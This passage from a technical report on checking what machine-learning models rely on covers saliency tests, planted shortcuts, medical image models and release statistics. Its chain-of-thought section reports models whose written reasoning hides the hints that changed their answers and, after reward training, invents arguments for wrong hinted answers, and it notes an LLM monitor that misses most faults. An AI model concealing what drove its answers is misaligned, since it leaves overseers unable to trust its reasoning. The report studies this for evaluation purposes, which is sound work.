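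Retraining made a large difference in their results. An ordinary network got 76.7% of ImageNet's test images right. When the researchers removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the first network was trained on. In a smaller experiment, they made artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

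Three common methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than a random ranking once the networks were retrained. Plain gradients had passed the weight-randomisation check, so a method can depend on the model and still be poor at finding the most informative pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

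Retraining can mislead anyone checking a particular model, because the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a melanoma classifier relies entirely on stickers, and its heatmap correctly highlights them. If the developers remove the stickers and retrain, the new network may learn to use the lesions instead and be almost as accurate. The correct heatmap would then look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when features are redundant, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test favours blurry maps. Removing and retraining is therefore more useful for comparing saliency methods than for judging a finished model.

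### Changing only the suspected cue

When evaluators already suspect a particular cue, they can change it and leave the rest of the input alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. They take inputs that do not contain the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They then add the cue and count how many answers switch to that class. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and *j* the associated class, the score is

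P[*f*(*x* with the cue) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*].

A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class tested. For Models A and B, the evaluator would add a sticker to photographs that each model had labelled malignant. All of Model B's answers would switch to "benign", for a score of 1, and none of Model A's would.

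Removing a cue can give a very different result from adding it. Model B called all 400 stickered benign lesions in the test set benign because of the stickers. With the stickers removed, it would classify by the lesion and still call 75% of them benign, so only 100 answers would change. Someone who tested only removal might conclude that the stickers mattered in just those 100 cases, although they determined the answer in all 400.

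An edit can also leave traces, such as a sharp border around a pasted sticker. Evaluators should therefore make a comparable but harmless edit as a control. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping random patches the same size as the side markers on their X-rays.

A high score shows that the cue can determine the answer. How often it does so when the model is in use depends on how common the cue is and what else is in the input. To run the test, someone must also have thought of the cue and be able to change it separately. It is easy to add a sticker to a photograph, but much harder to change the signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray without changing anything else.

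### Planting a known shortcut

If evaluators don't know which cue to change, they have to hope that an explanation will reveal it. To test whether explanations can do this, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks with planted shortcuts. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. In the training images, one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers used the score above to confirm that the networks relied on the cue, and trained normal networks for comparison.

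They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table shows the similarity scores for gradient maps. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Task | Network that relied on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
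| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network did not depend on it as when it did. For dog breeds, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal map for a tag-dependent network than the tag-dependent network's own maps were. So a heatmap that highlights a hospital tag is a reason to test the tag, but not proof that the network used it. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

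TCAV, the concept test described earlier, gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the shortcuts directly, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results did not distinguish the networks with shortcuts from the normal ones.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, these were the median ratings:

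| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the classifier.

LIME seemed more helpful in the experiment with wolves and huskies, but snow is easy to see, and nearly half of the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. The dermatologist who rejected a melanoma classifier had also seen coloured artefacts beside the lesions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, so the matter isn't settled. A planted tag can show that a method misses obvious cues or raises false alarms, but a method that finds the tag may still miss a natural shortcut that is fainter, spread over the whole image or mixed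 with good evidence.

### Slipping a hint into a question

The reasons that language models state need a check of their own. Beger and colleagues found that the rules models stated for ConceptARC puzzles matched their output grids in over 90% of the cases examined, but this shows only that the rule could have produced the grid. As *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains, what really happened inside the model may be too complex to establish. Researchers therefore add a cue whose influence they can measure and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it:

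1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning mentions the hint as a reason for the answer.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported results for two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For one group of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

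Later measurements cover more models, and their results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 questions to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered every question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

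A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. Or they may leave it out because the final answer is a short summary. Either way, people who see only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint, and several companies now show users at most a summary of the reasoning.

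These percentages depend heavily on who or what classifies the reasoning. Young had three automatic methods classify the same cases, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between methods (kappa) was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. The difference between Anthropic's 25% and Young's 89.9% therefore doesn't measure progress since 2025.

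Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is worrying for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut that raises the test score is a helpful hint. Helpful hints are also harder to study, since a model that answers correctly on the second attempt may have solved the problem without the hint.

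### How training changes what the reasoning reveals

Anthropic expected that training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, with rewards for correct answers, would make it rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, by 63% and 41% of its starting value on two sets of questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

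In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

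*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) produced a similar effect with arithmetic. In training, 75% of the hints were correct, so a model could score about 75% just by copying them. Under ordinary training with rewards, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. The researchers also changed the hinted number, either in the question or in the model's written reasoning, to see which change affected the answer more. As training continued, the written reasoning affected the answer less and less, and changing the number in the question came to have the larger effect.

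The study also tested training methods meant to prevent this. One, CoT Gradient, made the use of hints visible in the reasoning and substantially raised accuracy when the hint was wrong. Developers can therefore influence how much the reasoning reveals, at least on simple arithmetic. Evaluators should repeat the hint test after any further training, because an earlier result may no longer hold.

### What a missing hint means

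Some researchers object that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives an example in which the reasoning written after a hint skips options such as glaciers and grasslands and goes on to the hinted answer. Those steps may have led the model to that answer, even if the hint affected which steps it wrote. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways this could happen, such as the hint causing one very poor inference or slightly biasing many sentences. Researchers can investigate by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and recording how the final answers change.

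So a model can fail the hint test even though its reasoning produced the answer. The omission still matters for a release decision, because someone reading the reasoning would not discover the shortcut.

A hint test also reveals little about how often ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this without planting hints, by asking models to compare two things and then asking the same question in reverse. A model that answers yes both to "Is X larger than Y?" and to "Is Y larger than X?", with a different argument each time, is making up at least one argument to fit its answer. The rate was as high as 13% for one model, but 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These low rates don't contradict Anthropic's results, because the reversed questions reveal one kind of inconsistency,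 while the hint test considers only cases in which a hint has already changed the answer. Anthropic also notes that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that on harder tasks models might be unable to avoid revealing what they relied on.

### An order of checks

An evaluator with limited time could proceed as follows:

1. List the cues that might act as shortcuts. For each one, make pairs of inputs that differ only in that cue, along with harmless control edits, and count how many answers change.
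2. If there may be other cues, choose an explanation method without looking at how well it agrees with people. Reject saliency methods whose maps stay the same when the weights are random. Then plant a shortcut of the kind that seems most likely in a copy of the model, and check that the method finds it there and does not report it in a normal copy.
3. Apply the chosen method to the real model and compare the result with the human reference. Delete the highlighted features and check that the output changes more than when the same number of random features are deleted.
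4. Treat anything suspicious in the explanations as a new cue and test it as in step 1.

For a language model, the pairs in step 1 can be questions with and without a hint, or patient records that differ only in the hospital's name. It is a useful lead if the model's reasoning mentions the hint or the hospital's name, but the evaluator should compare the answers even if it doesn't.

Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, so they recommend asking whether an explanation method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs. Orgad and colleagues add that an explanation should lead to better decisions than simpler methods would.

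Step 1 is often simpler, and sometimes it is all an evaluator needs. If the question is whether a sticker changes a diagnosis, an explanation adds little to a count of the diagnoses that changed. A hospital can do this count even if it can only use the model online and has no access to the weights. Explanations are worth the extra work when nobody knows which cue to change, or when changing it would also alter other evidence.

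## Finding out whether a good score predicts behaviour after release

The checks described so far show what a model relied on in the data at hand, but whoever decides on release needs to know how it will perform on other data. People usually assume that a model which relies on the same reasons they do will perform better in new conditions. This assumption combines the claims that a bad score predicts failure, that raising a model's score improves the model, and that a good score predicts success. Researchers have plenty of evidence for the first claim, mixed evidence for the second and very little for the third.

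### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

The AUC of 0.931 is itself suspicious, because the same network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when the researchers tested each hospital separately. AUC measures how often, in pairs of X-rays with and without pneumonia, the one with pneumonia gets the higher score. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays, against 1.2% at the NIH), so about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A rule that ranked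 every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, whatever the lungs looked like, would get all of these pairs right. It would also get half credit for the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, since one that they trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two, relying partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the picture.

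The researchers tested whether networks use such differences by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
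| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better a network did at the hospitals that supplied its training data, the worse it did in Indiana. The order in the last column may be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and each figure is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. But the drop between the last two columns was statistically significant for all four uneven sets, and almost zero for the even one. An evaluator who discovered that a network was recognising hospitals would have been right to expect worse results elsewhere, as in the COVID-19 X-ray study.

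However, a model that uses a shortcut can still be the best one available. In the original data, the score of the network trained on both hospitals dropped the most in Indiana, but it was still 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on one hospital. The network was trained on more X-rays, and some of what it learned from them was presumably about pneumonia. A bad score for a model's reasons shows that its test result is probably too high, but not that another model would do better.

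### Medical questions without the image

Test accuracy can also hide differences between models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal accuracy on ordinary test data performed differently on stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. This problem is called underspecification because the training data and method don't determine which of many equally accurate models developers get. Ordinary test accuracy can't help developers choose between these models, so a measure of the models' reasons would be especially valuable.

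The simplest stress test for a model that answers questions about medical images is to remove the images. Gu, Fu and colleagues tried this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using diagnostic questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 85% with the images. Without them, Gemini fell to 75% and o3 only to 83%.

Many of those questions evidently don't need the image, so the researchers also selected 175 questions from another journal, all of which clinicians agreed do need it. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image dropped to 20%, which suggests that it had been using familiar combinations of answers.

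*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models from 2025 kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on six collections of visual questions when the images were missing. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model they tested and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Leading models also described images that nobody had supplied. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing skin photograph, melanoma was among its most common answers, so a healthy user whose upload failed could get a frightening diagnosis.

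These results are mainly evidence against the tests, because a model might guess well from the text when there is no image and still use the image properly when there is one. Grading the reasoning as well as the answer makes it easier to see how much performance drops without the image. With blank images, five models tested in *OpenMedReason* (2026) lost roughly 25% of their accuracy but 30–51% of their reasoning score.

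Replacing the image with a different one is more informative than removing it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a particular disease. They then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Four systems used the image, but changed only 48–60% of the answers they had got right the first time. Some labels may have been wrong, but two radiologists who read 200 of the cases scored 86% and 82%, while no system scored above 73%.

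Replacing an X-ray with a different one changes everything in the picture. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) therefore erased only the lesion and used software to fill in the area. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their score, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images for which a model answers "absent" or refers the case to a doctor, minus the same share for the control images. If a model does this for 60% of the erased images and 15% of the controls, its gap is 0.45. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit.

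Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were right on 83–89% of the images with a lesion. They also reported the lesion on 41–62% of the images from which it had been erased, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Erasing can leave traces that a model might legitimately detect, but on 20 erasures that specialists had accepted, the nine models still reported the lesion 43% of the time. They also raised false alarms on 9–31% of unedited images without a lesion. In a clinic, false alarms like these would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies, but none of these studies counted them in clinical use.

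### Training a model on people's reasons

If bad reasons cause failures, training a model to use better ones should prevent some of them. Ross and colleagues, who hid grey squares in pictures of digits, proposed a penalty for relying on anything outside the region that people marked. During training, the network minimises

classification loss + λ Σ (1 − *m*ᵢ) *g*ᵢ²,

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if people marked pixel *i* as relevant and 0 if they did not, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the network's log probabilities with respect to that pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An unmarked pixel with a gradient of 3 adds 9λ to the loss, while a marked pixel adds nothing. The penalty works well on artificial data. According to Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, later methods of this kind have mostly brought small gains in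 accuracy on real images.

If a model becomes more accurate after being trained to use the reasons people use, that doesn't show that those reasons caused the gain. *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined models that answer questions about photographs. Other researchers had improved such models by training them to rely on the regions people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues trained models to rely on irrelevant regions instead, and accuracy rose about as much. The extra training task probably helped, regardless of the regions used, by making it harder for the models to learn which answers are common.

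People may not need to mark the regions themselves. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), a program learned which parts of an image matter for the task, and the researchers trained a classifier to rely on those parts. In one test on an unfamiliar collection of photographs, the classifier scored 96.6% and the best alternative scored 91.9%.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers used people's judgements of similarity instead of marked regions. People had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. The researchers adjusted a large image model, the teacher, until it made the same choice as people 61.7% of the time, up from 44.2%. (People's own consistency limits the score to about 66.7%.) They then used the teacher to judge ten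 million new sets of three pictures, and trained other models to reproduce its judgements. Before this training, one model represented lizards much like plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it represented them more like other animals.

The trained models did better on several kinds of new data:

- With a single labelled example of each class to learn from, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons.
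- In tests where a model learns "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognise others, every type of model improved.
- On photographs chosen because image models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The average gain across all the altered versions of ImageNet was 2.6 points, but models of one type became slightly worse on corrupted pictures and on drawings and sculptures.

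Muttenthaler and colleagues also ran a control that the work on visual questions had lacked, repeating the procedure with the original teacher, before it was adjusted to people's choices. Most of the gain in learning from a single example remained, so that part came from copying a strong teacher. The human judgements added a small further improvement in 80 of 110 comparisons. They may have mattered more for the unfamiliar breeds, because the teacher itself improved on those tests after the same training, and it is unlikely to have gained by copying itself. Training directly on the 4.7 million original human judgements, without a teacher, usually left models less accurate on ImageNet than no extra training at all.

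Training on human judgements can therefore improve a model, as it did for the judge models that learned to match experts' reasons. But the size of the benefit depends on the method. Only comparison with a control model trained with wrong human data, or none, can show how much of the benefit came from people's reasons.

### Whether the model with the better score does better

In a recent example, Gurram and colleagues' own model did worse on further tests than expected from its score. They trained MedScope-4B on erased and control-edited images, and its evidence sensitivity gap was 0.76, far above those of the nine commercial models. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each with one frame that showed a polyp and one from the same patient that did not, it did no better than the model they had started from. On edited images from new sources, it still reported few erased lesions,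 but it recognised only 47.6% of the lesions that were present, compared with 74.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers later added unedited images to the training, and the new version beat two of three commercial models on pairs from a hospital outside its training data. However, they had chosen this training to fix a failure they already knew about.

Viviano and colleagues ran the most direct test of overlap scores. They trained networks on two X-ray tasks in which a shortcut worked during training and was reversed in the test images. In the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the training images with the disease came from a Spanish collection and 10% from the NIH, and the test images had the opposite proportions. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray beam. They compared ordinary training with several methods meant to make a network rely on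 the relevant region. One of these, ActDiff, penalises a network if its activations change when the researchers scramble everything outside the region. The table shows results for five methods, with overlap measured as the IoU of gradient maps.

| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
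| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Training on scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

An evaluator who chose the pneumonia network with the highest overlap would have picked GradMask, which did no better than guessing. The best pneumonia network, ActDiff, had a lower overlap than the ordinary network. On the heart task, the method with the highest AUC also had one of the lowest overlaps. Overlap and accuracy rose together only on artificial pictures, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner.

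The methods could also reduce performance. When the researchers removed the link between beam direction and pneumonia, ordinary training reached 0.76 and ActDiff only 0.60. A developer who doesn't know whether conditions will change could therefore lose accuracy by guarding against a shift that doesn't happen. The gains in the table are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned every method on images in which the shortcut had already reversed. A developer preparing for an unknown hospital would have no such images.

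These results count against overlap scores more than against the idea that good reasons help. The gradient maps may not have shown what the networks actually used. The direction of the beam alters the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network could use that shortcut while relying only on the marked region. For the heart task, the "relevant region" was only a circle that cut off the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues also note that their datasets were small and the shifts extreme. Because the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, the study provides little evidence about performance at an entirely new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tested networks at new hospitals, but they examined whether heatmaps could identify individual errors, and found that confidence did so better.

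Muttenthaler and colleagues' results are weak evidence that agreement with people can predict performance on new data. They trained three networks of the same design in different sizes. At first, the smallest agreed with people most often (39.3%, against about 35% for the other two) and did best on the unfamiliar breeds. After training on the teacher's judgements, the largest agreed most and did best. But three networks is a very small sample, and the pattern does not hold across different types of model. Before any adjustment, the teacher did best on those tests, although it agreed with people less often than another image model, DINOv2 (44.2% against 51.2%).

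### How to test the promise

A study of whether good scores promise success would need many models, and hospitals that had no part in building them. It could run like this:

1. Collect about 50 models for one task, such as detecting pneumonia, that are about equally accurate at the hospitals that supplied their training data. They should differ in design, training data and random starting weights, and nobody should have trained them to raise the score.
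2. Score each model's reasons, and publish the scores before anyone sees results from other hospitals.
3. Test all the models at ten or more new hospitals, on patients who arrive after that date.
4. For every pair of models, count how often the one with the better score is also more accurate at the new hospitals.

The score is useless for choosing between two models if the better-scoring one behaves better after release only half the time, but it would be a good way to break ties if that happened in 70% of pairs. Models trained to raise the score belong in a separate comparison, because training can raise a score without the improvement carrying over to ordinary images, as happened with MedScope-4B.

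The study should include a placebo, such as an overlap score calculated with outlines from the wrong patients. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used a similar control when training an image model. One copy of the model learned from records of where people looked in each picture, and another learned from the same records matched to the wrong pictures. The first agreed with people more, so the content of the records mattered, not just the extra training. If a placebo score predicted success at new hospitals just as well as the real score, the human reference would add nothing to the prediction.

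Each hospital would also have to supply enough patients with the disease. Zech and colleagues had only 39 cases of pneumonia in Indiana, so their AUC of 0.815 there was uncertain by 0.07 in either direction. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to 0.02 would take about 12 times as many, or nearly 500. Comparing two models on the same X-rays would take fewer cases, because a difficult set of patients affects both scores.

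Finally, the researchers need to compare the score with simpler predictors. They could test how well each model's accuracy at one of the new hospitals predicts its accuracy at the other nine. If accuracy at one hospital is a better predictor than the score, evaluators should put their effort into obtaining X-rays from one more hospital.

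## Setting the rule for a release decision

No score for a model's reasons reliably predicts how the model will do at a new hospital, but somebody still has to decide whether to release it. A release rule is a condition the model must meet before anyone uses it. Evaluators should set the rule before they test the model. Otherwise, they can pick a rule that lets the model pass, just as they can with the saliency method and cut-off.

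### Naming the use, the harm and the limit

In an invented example, family doctors will use a melanoma classifier to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. The evaluators want to prevent missed cancers. They suspect that the model treats a sticker beside a lesion as a sign that the lesion is benign, as Model B did. They set a minimum accuracy for malignant lesions and another for benign ones, and they require that at most 5% of the model's correct answers depend on a sticker.

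They also have to define a bad case. As with Model B, removing the sticker would miss many bad cases, so they add it instead. For each sampled photograph with a sticker, they copy the sticker next to a lesion that the model has correctly called malignant. If the model then calls that lesion benign, and a plain patch of the same size doesn't have the same effect, they count the model's answer on the sampled photograph as relying on the sticker.

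### Choosing the sample size

Suppose the evaluators check a random sample of 300 correct answers and find eight bad cases, or 2.7%. The share among all the model's correct answers could be higher, so the rule uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95% of samples. For an observed share *p̂* in a sample of *n*, the Wilson interval is

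(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 8 in 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.2%, so the model fails. For 16 in 600, the rate is still 2.7%, but the interval narrows to about 1.6% to 4.3%, so the model passes.

With a different interval, the model would have passed. The formula in most introductory courses, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 0.8% to 4.5% for 8 in 300. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, produces intervals that shrink to zero width as the observed share approaches 0 or 1. After no bad cases in 20 answers, it puts the true share at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which was one of the two best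 in its simulations of small tests with yes-or-no scores.

The main risk of a small sample is that a good model will fail. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model will pass if its true share of bad cases is 2.7%, which is well within the limit.

| Answers checked | Most bad cases allowed | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0 | 14% |
| 300 | 7 | 45% |
| 600 | 19 | 82% |
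| 1,200 | 45 | 99% |

A model whose true share is exactly 5% passes about 2% of the time at any of these sizes. Developers who believe in their model therefore have a reason to pay for a larger sample. But they have to choose its size in advance. If the model fails on 300 answers and they then add 300 more, they give a bad model a second chance to pass by luck.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

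Checking each answer by hand is slow, so evaluators may use an automatic detector, such as a language model that reads explanations and flags the suspicious ones. Suppose it catches 70% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, and that it flags 10% of the answers. By the formula given earlier for graders of reasoning, the true share is

(0.10 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.118, or about 11.8%.

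Out of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 100, of which 82 are bad and 18 are sound. It misses some bad answers, and the actual number is about 118. Epidemiologists call the method for correcting the flagged count the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical tests.

The 70% and the 2% are themselves estimates from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. If the detector flags a share *q* of *n* answers, and people have labelled *m*₁ bad and *m*₀ sound cases to measure its catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, the standard error of the corrected share *p* is roughly

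√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀) / (*c* − *f*).

With 600 answers and 100 labelled cases of each kind, their full method gives an interval from about 5% to 17%, including an adjustment for small samples. A perfect detector that flagged the same number of answers would give an interval less than half as wide.

This uncertainty can reverse a decision. If the detector flags 16 of 600 answers, the corrected share is 1%, but the upper end of the interval is 5.1%, so the model fails. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, since nearly all the answers are sound. With 400 labelled sound cases and the same 2% false alarm rate, the upper end falls to 4.0% and the model passes. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining effort between sound and unsound cases according to how much uncertainty each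 contributes.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. People labelled 164 pairs of points as similar or dissimilar, and GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The model then classified 65,704 pairs. To calculate the intervals, the researchers resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from one paper are not independent. For the same reason, a test set with several photographs of the same patient should be resampled by patient.

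The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled cases and on the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when evaluators estimate the rates from one model's labelled answers and reuse them for another model. Fiedler summarises a detector by *J*, which is *c* − *f* in this report's notation. On biology questions, one language-model judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, reusing the rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Because the correction divides by *J*, a mismatch in the rates causes a larger error when the detector is weak.

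A detector that flags nothing doesn't set an upper limit on the fault rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that monitored automated customer transactions reported no faults in a batch, although it recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. The system could have been sound, or the monitor could have missed its faults, and only human labels could distinguish the two cases.

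### An average or a limit on the worst group

Suppose the 600 answers in the worked example came from three clinics.

| Clinic | Bad cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Second | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Third | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| All | 16 of 600 | 2.7% | 1.6% to 4.3% |

The model passes on average but fails at the third clinic, perhaps because the stickers are there. Good results elsewhere don't help that clinic's patients. An average overlap score hides problems in the same way. A model that scores 0.9 on 560 answers and 0 on the other 40 averages 0.84, the same as a model that scores 0.84 on all 600, but only the first has a set of answers that ignore the lesion altogether. The dermatologist rejected the melanoma classifier after looking at such a set, which the average would have hidden.

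An average is suitable when mistakes are about equally harmful and spread evenly. When mistakes can fall mainly on one group, or one pattern is much more dangerous than the others, the rule should set a separate limit for each group or pattern. Separate limits require more test answers. With 200 answers per clinic, at most three may be bad. A model whose true share of bad answers is 1% at every clinic would meet that limit at any one clinic 86% of the time, but at all three clinics only 63% of the time. With 400 answers per clinic, it would pass at all three more than 99% of the time. The evaluators also have to name the groups in advance, because if they divide the patients in enough ways, some group will look bad by chance.

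### What a missed fault and a delay cost

So far the 5% has been arbitrary. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes how the value of each outcome determines when to act. In its example, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1. The doctor should order a biopsy when the chance of disease is above that amount, which means above 50% if the amount is 0.5 and above 10% if it is 0.1.

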